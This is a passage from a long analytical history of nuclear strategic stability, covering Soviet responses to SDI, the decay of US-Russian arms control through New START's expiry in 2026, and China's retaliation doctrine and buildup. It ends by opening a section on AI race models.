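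Soviet scientists made the fullest case against SDI. In 1983 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov formed a committee with colleagues including Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet space research institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, an expert on the United States. They studied how the Soviet Union could defeat a shield in space. A missile whose engines burned out sooner would give a laser less time to hit it. Decoys would force the defense to attack many false targets, and small weapons could destroy the satellites it depended on. The committee estimated that such measures would cost a few percent as much as the shield.

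These studies repeated much of what Garwin and Bethe had written about Sentinel in 1968, and the scientists discussed them with American colleagues. Soviet arms designers wanted money to build a similar system, and in 1985 the government approved large research programs on missile defense. The scientists used their studies to offer the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a cheaper response than copying the Americans. Either course was compatible with the Soviet Union's interest in keeping its deterrent, so expert argument could affect the choice. Adler's theory explains this choice better than it explains the 1968 decision to negotiate.

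At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev would not agree to deep cuts in missiles unless Reagan kept SDI in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Four months later Gorbachev dropped that condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which the two leaders signed in December 1987. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, found from Soviet documents that SDI caused serious concern but was not decisive in advancing the negotiations. American admirers of SDI have often argued instead that it forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. The timing supports Podvig, since the most important Soviet concession came after officials had concluded that they could overcome SDI.

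Some of Hines's witnesses remembered the SDI years as a time when the Soviet Union had to catch up technologically. Both accounts can be right, because the designers got their research programs but the political leaders did not let the fear of SDI stop arms control for long.

### The same test in Washington

American behavior does not fit the shared-doctrine explanation much better. The United States kept its MIRVs and continued to aim many of its weapons at Soviet forces. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced plans for limited nuclear strikes. He told Hines that he had deliberately moved away from mutual assured destruction in public because he feared Soviet leaders would otherwise doubt that the United States would risk its cities for Europe. In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on attacking Soviet leaders and military forces.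 The United States later deployed new missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened silos.

Soviet planners read these decisions much as Pipes read Soviet ones. Each side inferred a plan of attack from the other's silos and missiles. Nearly all of Hines's witnesses thought that the United States was preparing a first strike. American silos stood close together and seemed weakly protected, and the witnesses concluded that nobody would base missiles that way in order to fire second. The American engineers had used a different standard of damage and considered the silos strong enough.

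In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green asked why the United States competed so hard in the 1970s if nuclear weapons had made competition pointless. He argued that many American officials did not believe the stalemate was permanent and hoped to gain from their lead in technology. In the *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution that Failed*, Scott Sagan replied that military organizations deserved more of the blame, and Jayita Sarkar called for more attention to the arms industry. Hines and Podvig both found that industry did much to drive the Soviet buildup, which gives Sarkar's suggestion some support from the Soviet side.

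One American choice does support the shared-doctrine explanation. In 1972 the United States gave up nationwide missile defense even though it led in the technology. A government that sought only to limit what its rival did better would have kept that advantage. But Congress had become unwilling to pay for the system, so even this evidence is mixed. Reagan's return to the idea of nationwide defense in 1983 also showed that American belief in the doctrine depended on who was president.

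Each government therefore kept the kind of damage limitation it was good at. The United States had accurate missiles and skill in hunting submarines, while the Soviet Union had large missiles and deep shelters. In the arms talks of the 1980s, both tried to use strategic stability to justify what they wanted, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025).

### Three answers about vulnerability

Soviet leaders' calculations, the 1972 exercise and the money they spent to make retaliation possible are very strong evidence that they knew their own country was vulnerable. They were less certain that the United States was equally vulnerable, because they doubted that enough of their missiles would survive and receive the order to fire. They therefore accepted Soviet vulnerability as a fact more fully than they accepted mutual vulnerability.

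Soviet officials acknowledged mutual vulnerability, first in the SALT talks and later in public. At Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The Soviet statements were sincere, since officers who had worked on the war plans said much the same to Hines when they no longer had any reason to flatter the Americans. But an official could agree that nobody would win a nuclear war and still think his country should try to limit the damage it suffered.

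There is little evidence that the Soviet government ever chose to preserve mutual vulnerability for its own sake. It did limit missile defenses, which preserved part of that vulnerability, and it kept to the main limits for as long as the Soviet Union existed. Soviet interests adequately explain that restraint. Some Soviet scientists and diplomats came to believe the American argument, and from 1983 Soviet leaders used it with conviction against SDI. By 1990, when the two governments issued a joint statement on strategic stability, they had a common vocabulary and a treaty that had lasted 18 years, but they had never agreed that either should remain vulnerable.

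## How American and Russian definitions of stability parted, 1990–2026

On 1 June 1990, at a summit in Washington, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued the fullest definition of strategic stability that their governments ever agreed on. They promised to seek treaties that would remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, reduce the number of warheads on each missile and favor weapons likely to survive an attack. They also promised "an appropriate relationship" between offensive and defensive arms (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

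The promises about offensive weapons gave negotiators clear tasks, but the one about defenses did not, because the two presidents never said what relationship between offense and defense would be appropriate. Gorbachev could read that promise as support for the ABM Treaty, and Bush, who was still paying for SDI, could read it as room to change the treaty.

### The START treaties

The two presidents signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads by the treaty's counting rules. No more than 1,540 of those warheads could be on heavy missiles like the SS-18, which meant 154 missiles with ten warheads each. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each heavy missile's silo would use 308 warheads and could destroy as many as 1,540, or five for each one used.

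In June 1992 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed on the outline of START II, which applied the 1990 definition more directly than any other agreement. The treaty would have eliminated all ICBMs with more than one warhead. An attacker would then have had to use two warheads to destroy one, so silos would no longer have been attractive targets.

START II never took effect. Its ban on land-based missiles with MIRVs would have hurt Russia more, because Russia kept most of its warheads on those missiles, while the United States kept many of its own on submarines. The Russian parliament approved the treaty only in 2000 and made it depend on the ABM Treaty staying in force.

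Russian officials did not yet agree among themselves about missile defenses. On the day they agreed on START II, Bush and Yeltsin endorsed a jointly controlled defense against small missile attacks. A senior Russian diplomat, Grigory Berdennikov, still called the ABM Treaty a "bulwark of strategic stability." Three days later, a group of Russian defense officials visiting Washington approved a resolution that the treaty should not prevent defenses against limited strikes.

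Savelyev (1992), in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, wanted to drop both the ABM Treaty and the idea of strategic stability. He argued that neither superpower had followed the theory, since both had built silo-based missiles with MIRVs, and that two countries that were no longer enemies should not plan around threats to destroy each other. He also thought defenses would make a first strike harder after deep cuts, because more of the victim's missiles would survive. That is true of defenses that protect missile silos, but defenses that protect the attacker's cities would weaken the victim's retaliation, a problem Savelyev did not address.

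### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The two governments kept the old formula for the rest of the 1990s. In June 1999 they called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). A year later, in the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000), Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed that the ability to deter remained a key aspect of stability.

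On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states," meaning hostile countries such as North Korea that were trying to build long-range missiles. He also said Russia was no longer an enemy, so the two countries did not need a treaty built on mutual suspicion. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II.

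The United States eventually deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, in Alaska and California. If the defenders fired four at each warhead, they could engage 11 warheads. Russia's last nuclear arms treaty with the United States later allowed it up to 1,550 deployed warheads, so this defense would have mattered only if an American first strike had already destroyed about 99 percent of them. Russian officials had a better argument about the future, because no treaty now limited interceptors and the United States was developing accurate non-nuclear missiles that might one day destroy Russian silos without the use of nuclear weapons.

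In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a maneuvering warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The weapons are evidence that the end of the treaty affected what Russia built, though prestige also gave Putin a reason to describe them that way.

### What each government added

The Russian idea of stability had grown much wider by then. *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) compared official Russian and American texts from 2010 to 2020 with the narrow definition, which covers only crisis stability and arms-race stability. The Russian texts added military concerns, such as missile defense, weapons in space and precise conventional weapons. They also added political concerns, such as efforts to destabilize governments, the flow of information across borders and interference in other countries'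 affairs.

| Text | Weapons | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet joint statement, 1990 | First-strike incentives, warheads per missile, survivability, link between offense and defense | Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons |
| Russian Military Doctrine, 2010 | Nuclear deterrent, missile defense, space weapons, precise conventional weapons | Attempts to destabilize states and regions |
| American Nuclear Posture Review, 2010 | One warhead on each ICBM, more time for the president to decide, no new warheads | Alliances |
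| Russian–Chinese declaration, 2016 | Any search for a decisive military advantage | Limits on the use of force, non-interference |
| Biden–Putin statement, 2021 | Future arms control | Reducing the risk of armed conflict |

Some of McDowell's readings are uncertain. The 2014 edition of the Russian doctrine replaced "strategic stability" with "global and regional stability" in several places, and McDowell treats the two phrases as equivalent. That is reasonable because the same threats follow both, but the drafters may also have wanted to keep the older term for nuclear matters. There is no such doubt about the 2016 declaration with China, in which Putin and Xi Jinping objected to treating strategic stability as "a purely military concept."

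Not every Russian expert accepted the wider meaning. In *Strategic Stability Revisited*, Zolotarev (2017) still explained strategic stability using the 1990 premise that neither side had a motive to strike first.

American officials focused more on nuclear weapons than the Russians did, but they too departed somewhat from the 1990 definition. In the 2010 review they called alliances and political relationships "the foundation of strategic stability." They also planned to rely less on nuclear weapons and more on missile defenses and conventional forces to reassure allies. As McDowell points out, Moscow considered both intensely destabilizing, so an American policy meant to improve stability made it worse by the Russian definition. American officials proposed talks to explain that the defenses were not aimed at Russia. The talks stalled over missile defense and short-range nuclear weapons,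 and Washington suspended them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

Joe Biden and Putin avoided the disagreement when they met in Geneva on 16 June 2021. They announced a "Strategic Stability Dialogue" without defining strategic stability, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. That autumn their diplomats set up two working groups, one on future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects," a title vague enough that either side could raise whatever it wanted.

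In December 2021 Russia published draft treaties under which NATO would have stopped admitting members and pulled back forces from Eastern Europe. American and Russian diplomats discussed these demands in January 2022 at a meeting of the same dialogue. Russia argued that NATO's position caused instability and so belonged on the agenda. The Americans replied that the two powers could not negotiate other countries' choice of allies. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and Washington broke off the dialogue.

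### The end of New START

By then only one treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed in April 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its preamble recognized the link between offensive and defensive arms, but the treaty set almost no limits on defenses.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits but stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections, which removed most of the predictability that the two governments had promised each other in 1990. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's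 *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century.

As of late November 2026 the two governments had not begun talks on a replacement. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, noted signals of American interest but said a full dialogue would require a change in American policy toward Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

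On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security." Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, asked what was left to maintain. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for it and did not mention a treaty to reduce nuclear arms, which China has always refused to negotiate because its arsenal is much smaller.

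The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among all three countries. He added that it would be rash to define stability only in terms of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The three presidents had not agreed on what the phrase meant, which is why they could all sign it.

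### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a missile shield over the whole United States, which he soon named Golden Dome. Earlier presidents had said American defenses were meant for rogue states and nuclear deterrence would deal with Russia and China. Trump's order also covered attacks by "peer" rivals, so his administration gave up the main assurance Washington had offered Moscow since 2001. The order also called for guaranteeing the American ability to retaliate, which fits the 1990 definition. But a shield over the whole country would go much further than protecting that ability.

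The plans include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty had banned. Because satellites orbit the Earth, only a few interceptors are near any launch site when a missile takes off. If one in 500 is close enough, the United States would need 5,000 interceptors to stop ten missiles launched together from one area, and 500 more for each additional missile there. On those figures, Russia or China could overwhelm the shield cheaply, but as in the 1960s, they might build the extra missiles even if the shield would never work.

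In May 2025 Putin and Xi called the program deeply destabilizing and accused the United States of denying the link between offensive and defensive arms. That link was part of the definition of stability that Bush had accepted in 1990. Lee reports in *China 5* that when Putin and Xi met again in May 2026, they repeated the criticism and called the United States "irresponsible" for letting New START expire. Russia had itself suspended the treaty three years earlier, and it still had a missile defense system around Moscow.

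### Is the concept worth keeping?

Some critics think the concept of strategic stability itself causes much of the trouble. Podvig (2012) called its pursuit the most serious obstacle to nuclear disarmament. If stability means confidence that no rival can undermine one's deterrent, a government can treat almost any new weapon as a threat to stability and plan for the worst.

He also argued that governments choose their standards to match the weapons they already have. In the early 1980s American intelligence estimated that after a surprise Soviet attack, the surviving American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles could each destroy about 70 percent of the Soviet economy on their own. American officials still worried this might not be enough. In the late 1980s Soviet planners, with more than 10,000 warheads, estimated that their retaliation would destroy about 80 American targets, and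 they seemed satisfied.

Moscow's record on missile defense supports Podvig's view. It set aside its objections when it wanted START I in 1991, better relations after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and New START in 2010. He thought that Russia returned to the subject after 2010 because it needed a justification for new missiles. His political remedy is for countries to build relationships in which they can choose to leave such threats out of their calculations.

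He goes too far when he says that neither side thought missile defense would be a serious problem by the time the ABM negotiations began. Kissinger's office told Congress in 1972 that limits on Soviet defenses were critically important, and the Soviet government had pressed for a treaty on defenses alone. Arbitrary numbers do not refute the whole theory, because a silo-based missile with ten warheads is a more tempting target than one with a single warhead, whether deterrence takes 80 warheads or 800.

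*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises a different objection, that the theory rests on a poor reading of history. Its founders feared another Pearl Harbor or another 1914, but most historians now explain those wars by political decisions, not by surprise or mobilization timetables. The Soviet SS-20, for example, was a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe from the late 1970s. It met a standard that Americans had urged on Moscow because it was hard to destroy in a first strike, yet it helped cause the last great crisis of the Cold War.

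Others wanted to keep the concept but narrow it. Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) collected essays for and against the idea. In one of them, *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued for returning to the fear at the center of Schelling's work, that the other side will strike first. On his definition, a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first because it expects the other to do so. Acton did not claim that stability in this sense would prevent every war. A government could still start one deliberately for political reasons, which he left to other kinds of diplomacy.

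The narrow definition is more useful for arms control because it gives negotiators a test: whether something changes what a country could gain, or fear to lose, by waiting. Sanctions and popular uprisings fail that test. Missile defenses that could weaken retaliation pass it, as do conventional missiles that can destroy silos or command posts. Applying the test consistently would bring back some of the subjects that American officials have tried to keep out of the talks and exclude most of the political ones that Russia has added since 1990.

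## China, the United States and nuclear vulnerability, 1964–2026

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made nuclear threats against China during the Korean War and again in a crisis over Taiwan in 1958, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. Despite these threats, China built its arsenal slowly. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, by the political scientists Fravel and Medeiros, puts the arsenal at about 75 warheads ten years after the test and at most 151 in 1985, when each superpower had more than fifty times as many.

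China's missiles were also easy to attack, because crews had to roll most of them out of caves, raise them and fuel them before launch. The first that could reach Washington entered service only in the early 1980s, more than a decade after the United States announced the Sentinel defense against such missiles. By the early 1990s, China had perhaps four missiles with that range.

### A few weapons that might survive

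Fravel and Medeiros trace this restraint mainly to two leaders. Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow in 1965 that China did not want many bombs and that "to have a few is just fine." In 1983 Deng Xiaoping told Canada's prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, they would "also suffer some retaliation." Deng was asking for less than McNamara, who had wanted to be able to destroy a third of the Soviet population, and neither Deng nor Mao ever defined how much retaliation was enough.

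Fravel and Medeiros took these remarks from memoirs, chronologies and collected works published in China. The Communist Party chose what to print, so the record is incomplete, but the forces China built support it. China kept its missiles unfueled in caves, and a government that planned to fight a nuclear war is unlikely to have done that. Poverty and technical trouble also held the program back, though the two scholars point out that China had enough nuclear material for a larger arsenal. The armed forces had little chance to argue for one because the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 had stripped them of expertise, and they began serious work on nuclear strategy only in the mid-1980s.

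A force this weak could not guarantee retaliation, but an attacker could not rule it out. Suppose China had 20 missiles and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only about one chance in eight of destroying them all (0.9 to the 20th power), and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Wu Riqiang, a missile designer turned scholar, called this strategy "first-strike uncertainty." It works only against a rival that is unwilling to risk losing a city at those odds.

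In 2006 China officially described its nuclear strategy for the first time, as "self-defensive," with a "lean and effective" force for counterattack. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, studied Chinese military textbooks, more than 60 articles from a Chinese military journal and interviews in Beijing. They found that the textbooks described only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which suited that plan. Cunningham and Fravel could not interview anyone who planned or operated the missiles, so their study is better evidence of how Chinese strategists reasoned than of what crews would do in a war.

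China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but it deliberately leaves unclear whether it would keep that promise if the United States destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles with conventional weapons. Experts in Beijing told Cunningham and Fravel that the government had decided what it would do but would not say. The silence may discourage such an attack, but it also gives Americans a reason to doubt the promise.

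### Deterrence, stability and falling behind

Chinese writers translate "deterrence" as *weishe*, but the Heritage Foundation's *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* warns that the two words have very different meanings. In American usage, deterrence means stopping a rival from doing something, while *weishe* also covers forcing a rival to do something, which Schelling called "compellence."

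Li Bin, a physicist who once directed arms control research at a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, defends the broader meaning in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016), a collection of essays by Chinese experts. He imagines a country that seizes a neighbor's land with conventional forces and then threatens nuclear war if the neighbor tries to take it back. The threat alone is deterrence, because it discourages an attack, but combined with the invasion it is coercion. Li argues that in old territorial disputes nobody can agree on who changed the situation first, so the American distinction between deterrence and coercion fails.

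This matters most over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. An American official who speaks of deterring China there means preventing an invasion, but a Chinese listener who regards Taiwan as part of China may hear a threat meant to force China to accept a separation it considers illegal.

The term "strategic stability" caused a different problem. Lu Yin, a Chinese colonel who wrote a chapter of the same book, associated it with two superpowers that had roughly equal forces and planned to destroy each other, and she thought it fitted badly when one side was far weaker. The American version also relied on openness, since the superpowers had exchanged data and inspected each other's missiles. A country with a thousand missiles can reveal where they are and still expect many to survive an attack, but a country with 20 that did so would make it easier for an attacker to destroy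 them all.

At unofficial meetings, American participants wanted to discuss predictability and avoiding miscalculation. Chinese participants proposed a "grand strategic stability" that would also include trade in civilian nuclear technology and cooperation against nuclear terrorism. Lu wrote that by 2016, neither country's experts had settled on what the phrase should mean in U.S.-China relations.

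Li describes another difference that leads Americans to misread Chinese research. American analysts look for an enemy with the ability and intention to do harm. Chinese analysts also worry about dangerous situations, above all falling behind in a technology others have mastered. China therefore learned how to build a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and then decided not to deploy it. After Reagan announced SDI, China started a broad research program that included tracking American work on missile defense. Americans who see such research may conclude that China intends to build the weapon. Li says the two countries have almost never seriously discussed China's fear of falling behind.

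The book is good evidence of what well-placed Chinese experts were willing to tell Americans. It is weaker evidence of secret policy, because several of the writers were serving officers or worked for the government.

### Should Washington say it is vulnerable?

Rust (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* that Beijing has long wanted Washington to accept mutual vulnerability. No American administration has plainly said that it does. In 2010 the Obama administration said for the first time that it wanted strategic stability with China, but it avoided describing the relationship as mutual assured destruction. In a 2019 paper for Brookings, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge called Washington "highly resistant" to the idea.

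One American reason for not acknowledging vulnerability to China is the effect on allies. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and depend on an American promise to use nuclear weapons to defend them if necessary. If a president announced that China could always destroy American cities, people in Tokyo might doubt that he would risk Los Angeles for them. Supporters of acknowledgment answer that Japanese officials already know what Chinese missiles can do, and that NATO survived decades in which the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. But NATO is a mixed precedent, because to keep its allies' confidence, the United States stationed hundreds of thousands of troops and thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe and planned limited nuclear strikes.

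Taiwan is a harder case because of the "stability-instability paradox," the idea that if nuclear war would be suicide for both countries, each may feel freer to fight a smaller war. NSI (2024) traces a strong form of this idea through Chinese nuclear strategy. Americans fear that if they admitted vulnerability, Beijing would expect them to stay out of a war over Taiwan. But the weapons create the paradox regardless of what either government says. The Chinese strategists whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed already thought that neither side would risk nuclear war over the interests at stake. An American statement might still change how Beijing judges American resolve, but there is no safe way to test this.

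The third reason is damage limitation. If war came, a president would want to destroy as many Chinese missiles as possible before they were launched. Li adds that threatening to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons is suicidal unless the country making the threat can first disarm its rival. He counts this as one reason for the size of the American arsenal, but says the main reason is that the United States wants to remain the world's leading power. He thinks damage limitation cannot fully succeed, because the attacker must know exactly where each enemy weapon is and may need several of its own to destroy it. This is a strong argument that the United States could not avoid retaliation altogether, but a weaker one against trying to reduce the damage, since destroying half of China's missiles could still save millions of Americans.

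Chinese experts also disagree about what they want from Washington. Lu rejected mutual assured destruction as a foundation for relations with the United States. She proposed instead that the stronger country should not try to reduce the weaker one's ability to retaliate. This would commit Washington to preserving American vulnerability, which would constrain it much more than acknowledging that vulnerability, because a president could admit that China can retaliate and still keep building interceptors.

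### How many interceptors threaten a small force?

Chinese strategists told Cunningham and Fravel that missile defense was the most serious American threat to their deterrent. They accepted that the United States worried about North Korea, but thought the radars and interceptors in East Asia went far beyond what North Korean missiles required. They also did not expect today's limits on the system to last.

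In 2015 China had about 60 missiles that could reach some part of the United States. Suppose each carries one warhead and an American first strike destroys 90 percent of them, leaving six. Suppose also that each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired six interceptors at each remaining warhead, using 36 of its 44, it would have about a 91 percent chance of stopping all six warheads.

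The next table shows how many interceptors the defender needs for at least a 90 percent chance that nothing gets through. In the last column, each missile also releases four decoys that look exactly like the warhead.

| Chinese missiles before the attack | Missiles that survive | Interceptors needed, no decoys | Interceptors needed, with decoys |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 6 | 36 | 180 |
| 400 | 40 | about 350 | about 1,700 |

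A defense far too small to affect Russia can therefore matter a great deal to a country that expects to have six missiles left after an attack. China relied on the attacker being unsure it had found every missile. With a defense, the attacker no longer has to find them all, because it can try to intercept the few that survive. China's obvious remedies are better decoys and more missiles.

The example favors the defender in some ways. It assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy or a design fault that defeats one would probably defeat them all. It also assumes that American forces could find nine out of ten Chinese missiles, many of them on trucks. Most of the experts Cunningham and Fravel interviewed doubted that American intelligence was good enough to do this. They still worried that a president might believe the defense would work, or that the defense would start an arms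 race even if it did not work.

### China's buildup

Cunningham and Fravel predicted in 2015 that China would keep its nuclear strategy and add modestly to its forces. *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, called a dramatic increase unlikely. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts.

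Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. According to Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, the Pentagon credits China with around 400 ICBMs and expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 called China's military buildup "historic," Noury (2025) reported in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*.

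Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on which country its leaders considered their main adversary. The force of the 1980s was meant for the Soviet Union, and the new one is meant for the United States, which has better sensors, more accurate weapons and a missile defense. Zhang disagrees with the many people in Washington who think that China has given up its old strategy and wants to equal the United States.

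The expected size of China's arsenal could mean that its leaders now want to be much more certain than Mao and Deng did that they could retaliate, or that they also want the weapons for something else. Li estimated that about 100 surviving weapons were enough to deter a nuclear attack. If only a tenth of the force survived, China would need 1,000 warheads to have 100 left, which is close to the number the Pentagon expects it to have. But in 2015 China had only about 83 warheads that could reach the United States, so it could not have met Li's standard even if all of them had survived.

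Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment who edited the 2016 book with Li, has argued that political leaders drove the expansion more than military planners did. He thinks they believed a larger arsenal would make Washington treat China with more respect. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) says that widening gaps in perception now shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does. That is plausible, and it would explain why nobody in Beijing has said how many weapons are enough. But Zhao has no access to the leadership's records, and a government that had chosen a number might keep it secret.

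The Pentagon says China is preparing to launch its new missiles once its sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Chinese officials could call this consistent with their policy of no first use, since the other side would already have fired. Launching early would help keep the silo-based missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but a false alarm could start a war, the danger Schelling described in 1958.

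### Two decades of talks

Regular nuclear discussions between American and Chinese experts began in 2004, and a second series followed in 2005. Both series were semi-official, with serving officials and military officers attending alongside scholars. The Defense Department paid for the second series, and the US Naval Postgraduate School and the Pacific Forum organized it. The two governments also held an official exchange on nuclear policy in April 2008, but it did not become a regular dialogue.

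The semi-official talks ended in 2019, when the American government withdrew its support. American officials had hoped the meetings would lead to formal negotiations, but Beijing kept declining. China had reasons to prefer informal talks, which let it explain its policy and study American thinking without revealing numbers or accepting limits.

After a video summit between Biden and Xi in November 2021, American officials hoped to restart talks. Nearly three years later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw little progress in official talks and found that unofficial ones had become rarer and less substantial. Chinese officials increasingly said the two countries should repair their political relationship first. Washington wants safeguards that keep working when relations are bad, while Beijing thinks such safeguards let the United States provoke it at less risk.

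On 6 November 2023 the officials in charge of arms control at the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry met in Washington, the first such meeting in almost five years. The Americans asked China to be more open about its forces and proposed practical steps to reduce risk. They later said that China had given no substantial reply. On 17 July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension was consistent with Chinese officials' earlier statements that politics came first, and it also spared them from answering questions about the silos.

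In November 2025 the Chinese government published a paper on arms control. It repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and said that China kept its nuclear forces at the minimum its security required, but did not say how many weapons that meant. It called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first, and criticized the pursuit of global missile defenses.

Contacts increased in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to seek a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability. In *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, Wu (2026) distinguishes this from Cold War strategic stability, which was based on mutual destruction. Trump and Xi repeated the phrase in Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Flash* (2026). They did not agree to limit nuclear weapons or missile defenses on either occasion.

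During the September visit, Trump urged Xi to join arms control talks with Russia. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the Chinese embassy replied on 15 October that consultations with the United States were possible if Washington created the right conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests. Earlier that month, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. Agreeing to this would be a real change for China, which has protected its weapons partly by hiding them.

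The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also reports that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in November to discuss nuclear risks. That promise is the most China has accepted so far. Rust notes that Chinese experts consider risk reduction much more likely than a treaty based on counting warheads. Risk reduction could include notice of missile tests or a better hotline, neither of which would require China to say how many weapons it has.

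### The argument of 1967 in reverse

Chinese officials and experts now tell Americans what McNamara told Kosygin, that missile defenses provoke the other side into building more missiles. Lu wrote that the classic American theory of arms control was still very popular among Chinese scholars, and she used it to explain why American interceptors were dangerous. The US government now gives Kosygin's answer, that a defense protects people and threatens only those who plan to attack.

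China asks for limits on American missile defenses but refuses to discuss the size of its own forces, whereas by 1967 McNamara was offering to limit both offensive weapons and defenses. The closest precedent for China's position is the Soviet proposal of December 1970 for a treaty on missile defenses alone. Like China today, the Soviet Union was then adding missiles quickly. The United States now wants talks about China's missiles but has refused for more than two decades to accept limits on its own defenses.

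Each government therefore has a program that the other would like to stop, as in 1971, when Kissinger and Dobrynin arranged a bargain. But the Soviet Union had caught up in ICBMs by then, so a freeze suited it. A freeze now would leave China with 600 warheads against an American stockpile of several thousand. Congress had also grown tired of paying for Safeguard, whereas both American parties have now supported missile defense for years. Satellites could count Soviet silos, but they would have much more trouble counting Chinese missiles on trucks and warheads in storage.

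An American admission of vulnerability would not remove any of these obstacles. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the ABM Treaty without such an admission, by bargaining over launchers and radars.

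## Ideas of what makes AI competition stable or unstable, 2013–2026

American and Soviet negotiators could limit launchers and radars because satellites could count them. Nothing in AI is as easy to count, and its most valuable product, a trained model, is a computer file that a thief can copy. Private companies also do most of the work. But the two questions that nuclear strategists learned to ask still make sense for AI: whether a situation gives an advantage to the side that acts first in a crisis, and whether it forces a rival to speed up.

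Most writers on the subject focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do, or on superintelligence, which would far surpass people at almost all of it. They fear that one country will build such a system first and dominate the rest, or that nobody will be able to control it.

### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

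A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between the teams, so when e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

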